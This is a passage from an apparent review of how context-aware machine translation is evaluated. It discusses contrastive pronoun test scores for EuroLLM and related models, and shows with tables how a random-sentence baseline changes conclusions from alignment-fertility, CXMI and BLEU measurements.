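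The French scores are stranger, because guessing would give 50%, yet EuroLLM-9B scored 6.7% without context and 13.2% with it. For the model to be wrong 93% of the time, some difference between the correct and wrong versions must be raising the score of the wrong one. ALMA 7B and 13B and TowerInstruct 13B also scored about 10% without context, while Llama-2 7B scored 90% and TowerBase 7B 94.5%. This split among related models looks more like an artefact of the test than a difference in their knowledge of French. Mohammed and Niculae call the contrastive trends surprising and put more weight on generative accuracy.

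Older results also make the higher score more believable. *A baseline revisited* (2022) lists accuracies of 66 to 80% on German ContraPro for earlier context-aware models, which are all far smaller than EuroLLM-9B. A score of 51% would put EuroLLM well below them.

Maka and colleagues didn't test EuroLLM without context, so the higher score alone doesn't show how much context helped. Still, a model that got every same-sentence item right and guessed on the others would score only 47%, so EuroLLM must be getting the rest of its correct answers either from the context or from having seen the subtitles in training. Running one release with both prompts on the same items, with and without context, would settle most of the disagreement.

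### Why a random baseline matters

A measure can respond to extra text even when the text is useless. Appicharla and colleagues' 2026 alignment study of human translations shows this most clearly, because it involves no translation model that could have used the context. A source word's fertility is the number of translated words that the alignment software links to it. Adding another source sentence to the input should lower the fertility of words whose translation depends partly on context.

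In German-English, however, a random sentence lowered pronoun fertility nearly two thirds as much as the previous sentence did. The human translation was the same in every condition, so only the alignment software can have caused this part of the drop.

| Fall in pronoun fertility | German-English | English-German | English-Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous sentence | 13.4% | 12.3% | 11.5% |
| Next sentence | 13.4% | 13.6% | 11.5% |
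| Random sentence | 8.5% | 7.4% | 11.5% |

Subtracting the random result leaves 4.9 points for the previous sentence in each of the first two columns, and nothing in English-Hindi. The next sentence lowered fertility at least as much as the previous one, although antecedents usually come before their pronouns. So the remaining 4.9 points may reflect words that neighbouring sentences share rather than antecedents.

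The baseline also changes the study's main conclusion. Appicharla and colleagues report that context affects function words, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions, more than content words, such as nouns and verbs. These are the average falls in fertility for the two groups, with the previous sentence and then with a random one:

| Words | German-English | English-German | English-Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
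| Function words | 6.7% / 4.8% | 8.4% / 5.7% | 7.1% / 6.7% |
| Content words | 4.8% / 2.9% | 5.1% / 3.0% | 6.5% / 4.5% |

With the previous sentence, function words always fall further than content words. After subtracting the effect of a random sentence, the drop in German-English is 1.9 points for both. Function words still fall slightly further in English-German, by 2.7 points to 2.1, but content words fall further in English-Hindi, by 2.0 points to 0.4.

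The same subtraction applies to measures of translation models. It reduces the multi-encoder model's French CXMI from +0.002 to zero and removes most of the hierarchical model's BLEU gain from Hindi and Spanish. For attribution shares, an irrelevant noun can serve as the baseline.

Tests that replace a model's context need a carefully chosen baseline. *Doc2FRC* (2026) compares models trained with different ways of presenting a document, and replaces their context with text from another document in another language. Two of the models lost a lot of BLEU, while a third lost very little even though it was trained with context. The small loss is good evidence that the third model largely ignores its context. The large losses are harder to interpret because the replacement was irrelevant and in an unexpected language. Using another document in the original language would show how much of the loss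 came from the missing content.
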